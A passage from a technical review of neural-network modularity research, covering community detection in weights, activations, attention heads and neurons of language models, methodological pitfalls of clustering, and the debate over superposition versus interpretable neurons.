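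Zhang and colleagues also split T5's layers more finely, into 96 groups each, and added random noise to the groups that scored highest on four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to near the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of neurons, adding noise to whole groups did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually selected neurons. They interpret this as a sign that neurons in a group cooperate. But they didn't disturb low-scoring groups, so it is unclear how much of the damage depended on the groups' functions.

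When Switch Transformer was fine-tuned with its last four layers restricted to the functional experts, it averaged 74.5% on seven tasks. It averaged 72.8% when restricted to the same number of other experts and 73.2% without any restriction. The differences are small, and the model could adapt to the missing experts during fine-tuning.

They also trained both models from scratch to see when the groups acquire their functions. The ranking of groups on each problem became largely stable after about 15% of training, whereas the ranking of single neurons stabilized only after about 75%. Averaging makes a group's score fluctuate less than its members' scores, but random groups, whose scores are also averages, took longer to settle than the real ones.

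More recent work builds the specialisation into training. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which all tokens of a document must use the same pool of experts. Subsets of its experts came to specialise in subject areas, and these subsets still worked when only a small fraction of the experts remained.

### Blocks of weights linked through skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, built a much coarser graph. Its nodes, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices, each containing millions of weights. Each layer has four in its attention part and three in its feed-forward part. They studied Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters.

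The edges depend on which skills the matrices seem to support:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require, out of a list of 53 such as working memory, planning and empathy. $S_{ij}$ is the number of questions in dataset $j$ that need skill $i$.
2. For each dataset, a pruning program removed the weights that mattered least for answering its questions. $D_{jk}$ is the share of matrix $k$'s weights that survived, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy that the pruning caused.
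3. The link between skill $i$ and matrix $k$ is $B_{ik}=\sum_j S_{ij}D_{jk}$.
4. The edge between matrices $k$ and $l$ is $P_{kl}=\sum_i B_{ik}B_{il}$, which is large if both have strong links to the same skills.

The method measures skills only through the datasets, so two skills that always appear in the same questions get identical links to every matrix, whatever happens inside the model. A matrix that keeps most of its weights for every dataset also gets strong edges to nearly all the other matrices.

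The Louvain method can return different communities each time it runs, so Bhandari and colleagues ran it 100 times. They recorded how often each pair of matrices was in the same community, then clustered the matrices by these frequencies. This reduces the effect of chance in the algorithm but does not correct any bias in the edges.

They also applied Louvain to the skills, linking two skills if both relied on the same matrices. They compared the resulting communities with four categories from psychology: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. For all three models, the adjusted Rand index stayed close to chance, between roughly −0.05 and 0.08, however much of each model they pruned. Skills may be organised differently in the models than in psychology, but the labels from ChatGPT or the indirect links could also have hidden a match.

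The communities of matrices differed in their mixtures of skills, with all p-values below 0.05. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the graph's edges already join matrices with similar skill profiles, so one would expect clustering to produce communities with different profiles.

Bhandari and colleagues ran a more independent test using fine-tuning. They matched datasets to the community with the most similar mixture of skills and trained only the matrices in that community. For comparison, they trained the same number of randomly chosen matrices, all the matrices, or none. Training the matching community changed the weights most but did not clearly improve accuracy over training the random selection, and training all the matrices worked best.

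The random selection was a demanding comparison because it replaced each matrix with one of the same type only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the two selections would perform alike even with specialised communities. Comparing a matching community with one matched to other skills would have tested specialisation more directly. The experiment also measures where a model can best learn a task, which may not be where it already performs the task.

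### Communities in the residual stream

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) treated the coordinates of the stream itself as nodes. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 4,096 coordinates each, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 2,560. OLMo's developers released versions from before and during training, so the researchers could check which findings already held before training.

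They ran 1,000 Wikipedia texts through each model and recorded the stream at the last token, before each attention part and each feed-forward part. At each point, they computed the correlation between every pair of coordinates and kept the 20 strongest for each coordinate, whether positive or negative. This rule gives neighbours even to a coordinate with no real partners. With 1,000 texts, a coordinate unrelated to the other 4,095 would still have 20 correlations of about 0.09 or higher in absolute value.

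Their main clustering method was a version of the Leiden algorithm that maximises

$$\sum_c\left(w_c^{+}-w_c^{-}-\gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $w_c^{+}$ and $w_c^{-}$ are the total strengths of the positive and negative edges inside community $c$, and $n_c$ is its number of coordinates. Unlike $Q$, this score compares a community with a fixed standard, $\gamma$, which they set to 0.001 per pair. A community of 100 coordinates has 4,950 pairs, so the positive edges inside it must outweigh the negative ones by more than 4.95. The method found between 6 and 87 communities at each point, and they changed gradually from layer to layer.

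To test whether the communities matter for computation, the researchers compared them with each layer's Jacobian, $J$, a matrix that describes how a small change in each coordinate entering the layer would change each coordinate leaving it. They calculated $J$ for the last token alone, excluding its attention to earlier tokens.

Fernando and Guitchounts first replaced the entries of $J$ with averages over pairs of communities and measured how much of the variation in $J$ remained. More remained than with random groups of the same sizes. But this was also true in all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, where the effect was larger than in any trained model, so it can't be evidence of learned modules. One possible cause is that an untrained layer changes the stream very little, so coordinates that belong together before the layer still do after it. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies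 of this kind always include an untrained network.

A second test did reveal an effect of training. For each coordinate $i$, they calculated the participation coefficient

$$p_i=1-\sum_c\left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the total strength of the coordinate's edges and $k_{ic}$ is the part that goes to community $c$. It is 0 if all the edges stay in one community and 0.75 if they divide equally among four. They then compared the tenth of coordinates with the highest values, which bridge several communities, with the tenth with the lowest.

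In the untrained OLMo, changing a bridging coordinate had no more effect on the layer's output than changing any other. After training, bridging coordinates had significantly larger effects in 24 of 32 layers. The difference was modest, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation. Bridging coordinates also had significantly larger effects in 16 of Llama's layers. In Gemma, their effects were significantly smaller in 13 of 42 layers and significantly larger in only four.

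The table gives the share of layers with a significant positive effect under each clustering method. Infomap finds groups in which a random walker tends to stay for a long time.

| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, a third of the way through training | OLMo, trained | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomap | 0% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 46.9% |
| Signed Leiden, resolution 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| Signed Leiden, resolution 2 | 0% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
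| Signed Leiden, fixed standard (main method) | 0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the pattern does not depend on the algorithm, although its strength does. In OLMo, all four methods show the effect growing with training. In Llama, however, the effect appears in about half the layers with two of the methods and almost disappears with the other two. They say they chose the main method because its partitions were stable, but it also gives the largest effects, so its figures are probably at the high end.

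These findings are correlations between two descriptions of the same network. In one experiment, the researchers altered the Jacobians in a simplified linear copy of the model, but they didn't target the communities. They never switched off a community in a running model, so its effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

### Attention heads and the need for a lesion

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph whose nodes are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two heads share an edge if the paper's method selects at least one of three possible communication channels between them. Louvain divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities, with a $Q$ of 0.283. In ten runs with different random seeds, the partition changed only moderately.

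All five of GPT-2's induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed its first occurrence, were in the same community in every run. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The result suggests that the communities reflect function, although heads in neighbouring layers may be more likely to share a community for other reasons.

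Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested clusters of heads by switching them off. To find the clusters, Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on any single token in 2,000 examples, estimated which heads' focus rose and fell together after removing the influence of all other heads, and applied spectral clustering. Xu used existing labels for the heads to help choose both the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the procedure was not fully automatic. The table compares the effect of switching off the chosen cluster with the average effect of switching off the same number of random heads. A positive number means worse predictions.

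| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text similar to that used for clustering | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
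| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the first four results as passes, but they are not equally convincing. On the artificial sequences, OLMo predicted only 1% of tokens correctly before the lesion, so there was hardly any ability to damage. The clearest result is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. However, all ten heads in that cluster were in the first two layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing early heads, regardless of which cluster they belong to. In Pythia, the loss barely changed but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so a single measure of damage can be misleading.

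In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the heads formed no recognisable clusters on natural text as a whole. Xu then grouped the examples by the experts they activated. In one group, the clusters matched the existing labels better than in any of ten random divisions of the examples. But switching off the best cluster improved the model's predictions, which shows that a cluster can pass a careful statistical test without helping the model.

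### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

The largest of these studies comes from the company Goodfire. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they estimated how much every feed-forward neuron influenced the prediction:

$$a_j=\left|h_j\,\frac{\partial\log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

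Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability the model assigns to its most likely token. Unlike co-activation, this score is low for a neuron that is active but doesn't affect the answer.

For each prompt, they selected the top five neurons in each layer. They then joined two neurons in a graph if both were selected for the same prompts far more often than their individual frequencies would explain. The Leiden algorithm divided this graph at six levels of detail, producing thousands of communities of up to 128 neurons, many of which spanned several layers.

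They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community explained a prompt, for a given set of layers, if it met three conditions:

1. Switching off the community's neurons in those layers changed the prediction substantially.
2. Switching off all feed-forward neurons in those layers also changed it substantially.
3. Switching off all of them except the community left the prediction nearly unchanged.

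A few neurons that matter for a large share of prompts stayed on in the second and third tests. The second condition is necessary because a prediction that doesn't depend on those layers would pass the third test with any community.

One community consists of six neurons in six layers that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". On prompts ending in "an", switching off these six neurons changed the prediction drastically (median KL divergence 4.99), while switching off six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When Shilov and colleagues kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the always-important ones, the median divergence was 0.05. The group comes close to the definition of a functional module because it has an identifiable sub-task and both kinds of lesion confirm it.

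The six neurons could largely replace one another. With the rest of those layers switched off, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing all of them raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 4.56. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group's function. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, depended heavily on one neuron. Removing that neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

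The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts. A random baseline reached 3%, because with thousands of communities and many possible sets of layers, some combinations pass by chance. For 3.3% of prompts, a single community explained at least 12 layers. Most of the functions were simple: a language model that labelled the communities assigned 42% of them to common phrases and 20% to making a particular token less likely, but only 4% to retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses communities whose function is spread over several tokens.

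No single partition captured all of these groups. The communities at any one level of detail explained at most 5.7% of prompts, while those from all six levels together explained 10.3%. Pooling the levels also lets a neuron belong to different groups at different levels, which a single partition doesn't allow. Shilov and colleagues suggest allowing overlapping communities from the start, since a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

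## What can make a partition misleading

A researcher who clusters a network has to decide how to measure the strength of an edge, which algorithm to run, what to compare the result with, and what to treat as a node. Each decision can produce clusters that reflect the method more than the network.

### The same function with different weights

Multiplying a rectified linear unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, changes the weight graph but not the network's outputs. The table gives the n-cut of two ways of splitting the six-unit network when only $a_2$ is rescaled.

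| Factor $c$ | $a$-units / $b$-units | $a_1, b_1, a_2$ / $b_2, a_3, b_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

A factor of 4 is enough to make the edges into $a_2$ so strong that the clustering instead cuts the weak edges leading out of it, regardless of how those edges affect the output.

Filan and colleagues fix the scale of each hidden unit when they train networks to be clusterable. After each training step, they put the unit's incoming weights and bias in a vector and compute its length $x$ (the square root of the sum of squares). They then multiply the vector by $\sqrt2/x$ and the unit's outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt2$. If $a_2$ has been scaled by 10, its incoming weights are 30 and 10 and its outgoing weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The procedure changes the incoming weights to 1.34 and 0.45 and the outgoing weights to 6.71 and 2.24.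 The original $a_2$ ends up with the same four weights, so scaling it by 10 no longer affects the result. When both hidden units are treated this way, the split into $a$-units and $b$-units again scores 0.50, and its rival scores 1.13.

The length $\sqrt2$ is a convention, chosen to suit a common way of setting initial weights. It makes the outgoing edges in the example five times as strong as the incoming ones, which gives the last layer most of the influence on the n-cut. Another convention would give the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit equal sums of squares, which produces the smallest L2 penalty of all the rescaled copies of a network. A partition that appears under only one of these conventions deserves little trust.

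A third option is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the sending unit's activation, measured on data, and divide it by that of the receiving unit. This gives an edge strength that rescaling cannot change. Filan and colleagues do part of this in networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's output during training. They divide the weights by the channel's running standard deviation and multiply them by the learned scale factor.

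Similarity graphs built from correlations or Lange and colleagues' other normalised measures avoid the problem because these measures do not depend on scale, but their unnormalised measures do. Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 makes its covariances ten times larger and its output sensitivities ten times smaller, so the unit becomes more prominent in the covariance graph and less prominent in the sensitivity graph. Shilov and colleagues' influence score multiplies a neuron's activation by a derivative with respect to that activation, so the factor of 10 cancels.

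### Small clusters and tied scores

Algorithms that maximise $Q$ tend to absorb small clusters into larger ones. From the formula for $Q$, merging clusters $X$ and $Y$ raises the score whenever

$$\frac{W(X,Y)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}>\frac{\mathrm{vol}(Y)}{2m}$$

The left side is the share of $X$'s edge weight that goes to $Y$, and the right side is $Y$'s share of the total volume. As the rest of the graph grows, the right side shrinks, and eventually a single weak edge between $X$ and $Y$ is enough to justify merging them. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this resolution limit in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007).

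The standard example is a ring of small groups. Every node in a group is linked to every other node in it, and one link joins each group to the next. A group of five nodes has ten internal links and two external ones, so its volume (the sum of its nodes' degrees) is 22, and the link to each neighbour accounts for 1/22 of that. In a ring of $n$ groups, each neighbour has $1/n$ of the total volume. Merging neighbours raises $Q$ when 1/22 is greater than $1/n$, which happens once there are more than 22 groups. With 30 groups, $Q$ is 0.876 if every group is its own cluster and 0.888 if the groups are merged in pairs, even though they are clearly separate in a drawing of the ring.

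Neural networks have far more weight between clusters than this ring does. If a weight graph has 12 clusters of equal volume, merging two of them raises $Q$ when one sends more than a twelfth of its weight (8.3%) to the other. In the plain digit networks, about 74% of a cluster's weight went to other clusters, an average of just under 7% to each of the other eleven. A slightly uneven spread would therefore lead to mergers. Fixing the number of clusters, as Filan and colleagues did, prevents this but makes the result depend on the number chosen.

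One remedy is to multiply the expected weight in $Q$ by a constant, the resolution parameter, with larger values producing smaller clusters. Another is to use a fixed standard per pair of nodes, as Fernando and Guitchounts did. Whether two clusters merge then depends only on their sizes and the edges between them, not on the rest of the graph. Either way, the researcher chooses the scale. Reporting several scales, as Shilov and colleagues did with six levels of detail, at least shows how much the clusters depend on that choice.

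The ring also shows that many different partitions can have the same score. With exactly 22 groups, merging two neighbours leaves $Q$ unchanged. Each group can stay alone or pair up with one neighbour, which allows 39,603 different partitions, all with a $Q$ of 0.864. An algorithm returns one of them, depending on its random start. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2010) found in *Performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the number of high-scoring partitions typically grows exponentially with the number of modules, and that partitions with almost the same score can differ substantially. A researcher who interprets only the best partition found may therefore be interpreting features that arose by chance in the search.

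Consensus clustering, a form of which Bhandari and colleagues used, reduces this risk. The researcher builds a new graph in which the strength of the edge between two nodes is the share of runs that put them in the same cluster. The researcher then removes the weak edges, clusters the new graph many times, and repeats the process until the runs agree. Suppose the runs on the ring of 22 groups pick from the tied partitions at random. Members of the same group are then together in every run, while members of neighbouring groups are together in only 28% of runs, so removing all edges below 50% recovers the 22 groups exactly. The researcher can apply the same idea to their own settings by varying the number of clusters or the resolution between runs.

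Consensus clustering averages over runs, so it cannot remove an error that every run makes. In a ring of 1,000 groups, the partitions with the highest $Q$ put nine or ten groups in each cluster, so two neighbouring groups would be together in about nine runs out of ten, and consensus clustering would merge them. The procedure also returns clusters from a random graph, but separate runs on such a graph usually disagree a great deal, so the level of agreement is worth reporting along with the partition.

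### Groups too faint to find

An algorithm can also miss groups that exist. The standard case is a random graph with two communities of equal size, in which a node has on average $k_{\text{in}}$ links to its own community and $k_{\text{out}}$ to the other. Any excess of internal links might seem sufficient for detection, given enough nodes. In fact, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

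$$k_{\text{in}}-k_{\text{out}}>\sqrt{k_{\text{in}}+k_{\text{out}}}$$

With 16 links per node, an algorithm can recover communities from the links only if nodes average over 4 more links inside their community than outside it. If nodes average 9.5 internal and 6.5 external links, the communities are real, but no algorithm can recover them from the links.

Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, extended this result to graphs with weighted edges. They studied algorithms that maximise $Q$ with an eigenvector. If the weights follow the same distribution inside and between communities, so that only the presence of links reveals the groups, their threshold simplifies to

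$$k_{\text{in}}-k_{\text{out}}>\sqrt{K\,\frac{\langle w^2\rangle}{\langle w\rangle^2}}$$

where $K$ is the average number of links per node, $\langle w\rangle$ is the average weight and $\langle w^2\rangle$ is the average squared weight. The fraction is 1 if all weights are equal and 2 if they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. With 128 links per node, the difference must exceed 11.3 in the first case and 16 in the second. Weights that have nothing to do with the groups act as noise, and a researcher who ignored them would find fainter groups.

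In an unpruned fully connected network, every unit has a connection to every unit in the next layer, so only the strength of the weights can reveal groups. Radicchi and colleagues derive a threshold for this situation too. For exponentially distributed weights with averages $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, it is

$$w_{\text{in}}-w_{\text{out}}>(w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{out}})\sqrt{\frac{2}{K+2}}$$

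A unit between two hidden layers of 256 units has 512 connections. By this formula, weights inside a group would have to be at least 13% stronger than weights between groups for clustering to find them. If only a random tenth of the connections existed, weights inside a group would have to be at least 48% stronger. These figures are rough, because the theory assumes a graph without layers, and because pruning removes the weakest weights, which might make the groups more distinct. They still suggest that finding no clusters in a sparse network is weak evidence that it has none.

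In Radicchi and colleagues' model, the noise in a similarity graph built from correlations disappears as the number of samples grows, so running the network on more inputs makes faint groups easier to find. For other graphs, they suggest replacing weights with their logarithms or ranks to limit the influence of a few very large values, but they leave systematic testing to future work. They prove their thresholds only for two equal communities, though simulations with the Leiden algorithm and more communities gave the same order of difficulty among the types of weights. They believe that no other algorithm can do better on weighted graphs, but this is unproven.

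### Asking whether the groups are worth having

Statistical block models offer a more principled way to decide how many groups a graph has, and whether it has any. A block model assigns each node $i$ to a group $b_i$ and gives each pair of groups $r$ and $s$ its own probability $p_{rs}$ of a link between their members. The probability of the whole graph is then

$$P(A\mid b)=\prod_{i<j}p_{b_ib_j}^{A_{ij}}\left(1-p_{b_ib_j}\right)^{1-A_{ij}}$$

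Block models suit layered networks because the members of a group need not be linked to each other. Watanabe and colleagues' mixture models use a similar idea, but the researcher sets the number of groups. Adding groups never worsens the fit to the links, so a fair method for choosing the number must penalize extra groups. One way is to choose the grouping that gives the shortest description, in bits, of the graph and the groups together.

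Suppose two adjacent layers have 20 units each, and 100 of the 400 possible links between them exist. Describing the links without groups takes about 325 bits. Now suppose that each layer consists of two groups of ten, and that 45% of the possible links between matching groups exist, but only 5% of those between other groups. Once the groups are known, describing the links takes about 256 bits, which saves 69. Recording each unit's group takes 40 bits and recording the additional link counts takes about 18, so using the groups still saves 11 bits overall. If the shares are 40% and 10% instead, knowing the groups saves only 37 bits, which is less than the 58 or so needed to record the groups and counts, and the method reports one group per layer. On a random graph, dividing the nodes almost never shortens the total description.

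The basic model can still mislead when some units have strong connections throughout and others have weak ones, because it will separate the strong units from the weak. A degree-corrected model gives each unit its own overall level of connection and uses groups only to explain what remains. This would help to distinguish genuine groups from the single channel of strong units that de Jong and colleagues found in trained networks. Weighted graphs need a further assumption about how the weights vary within each pair of groups. A shorter description shows only that the connections have a pattern, which was also true of the networks that memorised random labels.

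### What a comparison holds fixed

The shuffle test tests for less than its name suggests, as the six-unit network shows. Each of the network's two layers of weights contains two 3s and two 1s, which can be arranged in six ways per layer and 36 ways in all. Six of the 36 arrangements have the same n-cut as the original, 0.5, and none has a lower one. In four of these six, the units form two chains from input to output, as in the original. In the other two, one hidden unit has strong connections to both inputs and the other has strong connections to both outputs, so the best split separates early units from late ones.

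A sixth of all shuffled copies match the n-cut of a network that is about as clearly divided as its weights allow, and a third of those matches have a completely different structure. Ties become very unlikely in larger networks, but the difference in structure remains, so a researcher should check which layers the clusters occupy before interpreting a low n-cut.

Every comparison keeps some properties of the network and destroys others, and any of the destroyed properties could explain a difference.

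| Compared with | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Architecture | Anything training does, including making some weights much larger than others |
| Copies with all weights shuffled within layers | Architecture and the set of weights in each layer | Groups, but also strong and weak units or channels of strong units |
| Copies with only non-zero weights shuffled | The above and the pattern of links | The placement of strong and weak links |
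| Copies that keep each unit's total weight in each layer | Architecture and the strength of each unit | Groups, or the changed sizes of individual weights |

The studies covered here mostly used the first three. The fourth is easy to construct by choosing two units in one layer and two in the next, then adding a small amount to two of the four weights between them and subtracting it from the other two, so that every unit's total stays the same. In the first layer of the six-unit network, this can turn weights of 3, 1, 1 and 3 into four weights of 2, which removes the groups but keeps all the totals at 4. However, the copies no longer contain the same weights as the original, so it makes sense to use this comparison alongside the ordinary shuffle.

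A shuffled copy can also be a poor standard because it has unusual features of its own. Filan and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with only an L2 penalty. Before pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.55, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.10. The shuffled copies of fully connected networks trained with an L1 penalty had the same problem. A network that fails such a comparison may therefore still have groups, and one should check the cluster sizes in the copies before relying on the test.

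Lesion experiments need equally careful controls. Hod and colleagues matched their random groups to each cluster in layer and size, but not in total weight. Xu's random heads could come from any layer. Size matters because the damage may not be proportional to the number of units switched off. In Lan and colleagues' cat-and-dog classifier, switching off two small groups together did far more damage than the total from switching off each separately. A large cluster could therefore look important compared with smaller random groups even if its units had nothing in common.

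Well-matched controls can't correct for picking the most impressive cluster and reporting its score on the same data. Testing the candidate clusters on new data addresses this problem, as Shilov and colleagues did with their second set of prompts.

### Whether the unit is the right node

All these remedies treat each individual unit as a node. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such a neuron does two unrelated jobs, a partition that puts it in one cluster misrepresents its other job.

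The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has four units, and each of six concepts switches on a different pair of them. A unit in the next layer can detect a concept by adding the activations of the concept's pair and subtracting 1, as long as only one concept is present at a time. With pairs, 100 units could represent 4,950 concepts.

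Partitioning the four units fails. Dividing them into two pairs keeps two concepts intact and splits the other four across the pairs. If the six concepts are equally common, any two units have a correlation of −1/3, so all edges in the similarity graph are equally strong and no partition has a $Q$ above 0. The graph therefore does not show the layer's precise organisation.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because a network can spread each concept over several units even when it has no more concepts than units. This may have happened in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, where a change of coordinates separated two tasks that no assignment of whole units could separate.

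#### Clustering learned features instead

If units are the wrong nodes, a researcher can try to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate the activations $h$ of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Each feature $k$ has a fixed direction $d_k$ and a strength $f_k$ that is zero for most inputs, and $b$ is a constant. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and there can be many more features than units.

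*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) built a graph of these features, linking them according to how often they were active in the same stretch of text, and then applied spectral clustering. Features related to code and mathematics, for example, fell into a common cluster. Features in the same cluster also tended to have similar directions. Because the clustering did not use the directions, this agreement is evidence that the clusters reflect how the model arranges its activations.

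Clustering features by co-occurrence gives weaker evidence that the clusters do distinct jobs than clustering them by influence. Features for goals, referees and stadiums are active in the same football reports, even if they don't influence one another inside the model. Edges based on co-occurrence therefore reflect the text as well as the network, and separating the two requires lesions or edges based on influence. The features can also be artefacts. The summary scores that researchers usually report for autoencoders are often insufficient to show that the features reflect learned computation, so researchers should also run the same analysis on a randomly initialised model. They also have to choose the size of the dictionary.

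*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds features by factorising the matrix of feed-forward activations instead of training an autoencoder. Each feature is a sparse combination of neurons that are active together, linked to the inputs that activate it. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models' behaviour better than those of sparse autoencoders. The paper also found that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. This supports grouping neurons but counts against non-overlapping groups, since a neuron in a reused combination belongs to several features.

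#### The case for individual neurons

Much of the evidence from 2026 favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both images contain, and other neurons seem to mix concepts because they started by detecting one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

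Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's architecture for its unreadable last layer. Later design improvements, with the same training data and model size, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts together.

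For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly released model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job.

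In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and different tools, and thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the newer one. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata now judges that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even there, the tools and the standard changed between the two assessments. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

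A companion study avoids some of this dispute by testing what neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then looked at which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

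Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A similarity graph built from ordinary correlations includes all the activations between those limits as well, so activity that hardly affects the output can account for much of an edge's strength. Taking the absolute value of the correlation also treats two neurons that fire together and two that fire in opposite directions as equally similar. If a neuron's very high and very low activations have different functions, a better graph would give each its own node and count only strong activations.

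*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output is the same each time. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic in an upstream graph but have a clear meaning in a downstream one.

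A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time may still have more than one function, however. It could add one concept in recipes and another in legal texts, never both at once, and so belong in two groups. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons keep roughly the same output meaning when moved to most other layers, which is encouraging for clusters that span layers. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of them represented concepts related to the fact, and a neuron for a concept such as a country is likely to be involved in many facts.

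Readable neurons therefore don't guarantee that a partition of neurons is the right description. Nanda's other concern, according to Hindustan Times, is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to something harmful when it fires together with one that represents socks. Detecting this would require allowing groups to overlap and lesioning whole combinations of neurons, since the harm wouldn't be apparent from either neuron's description alone.
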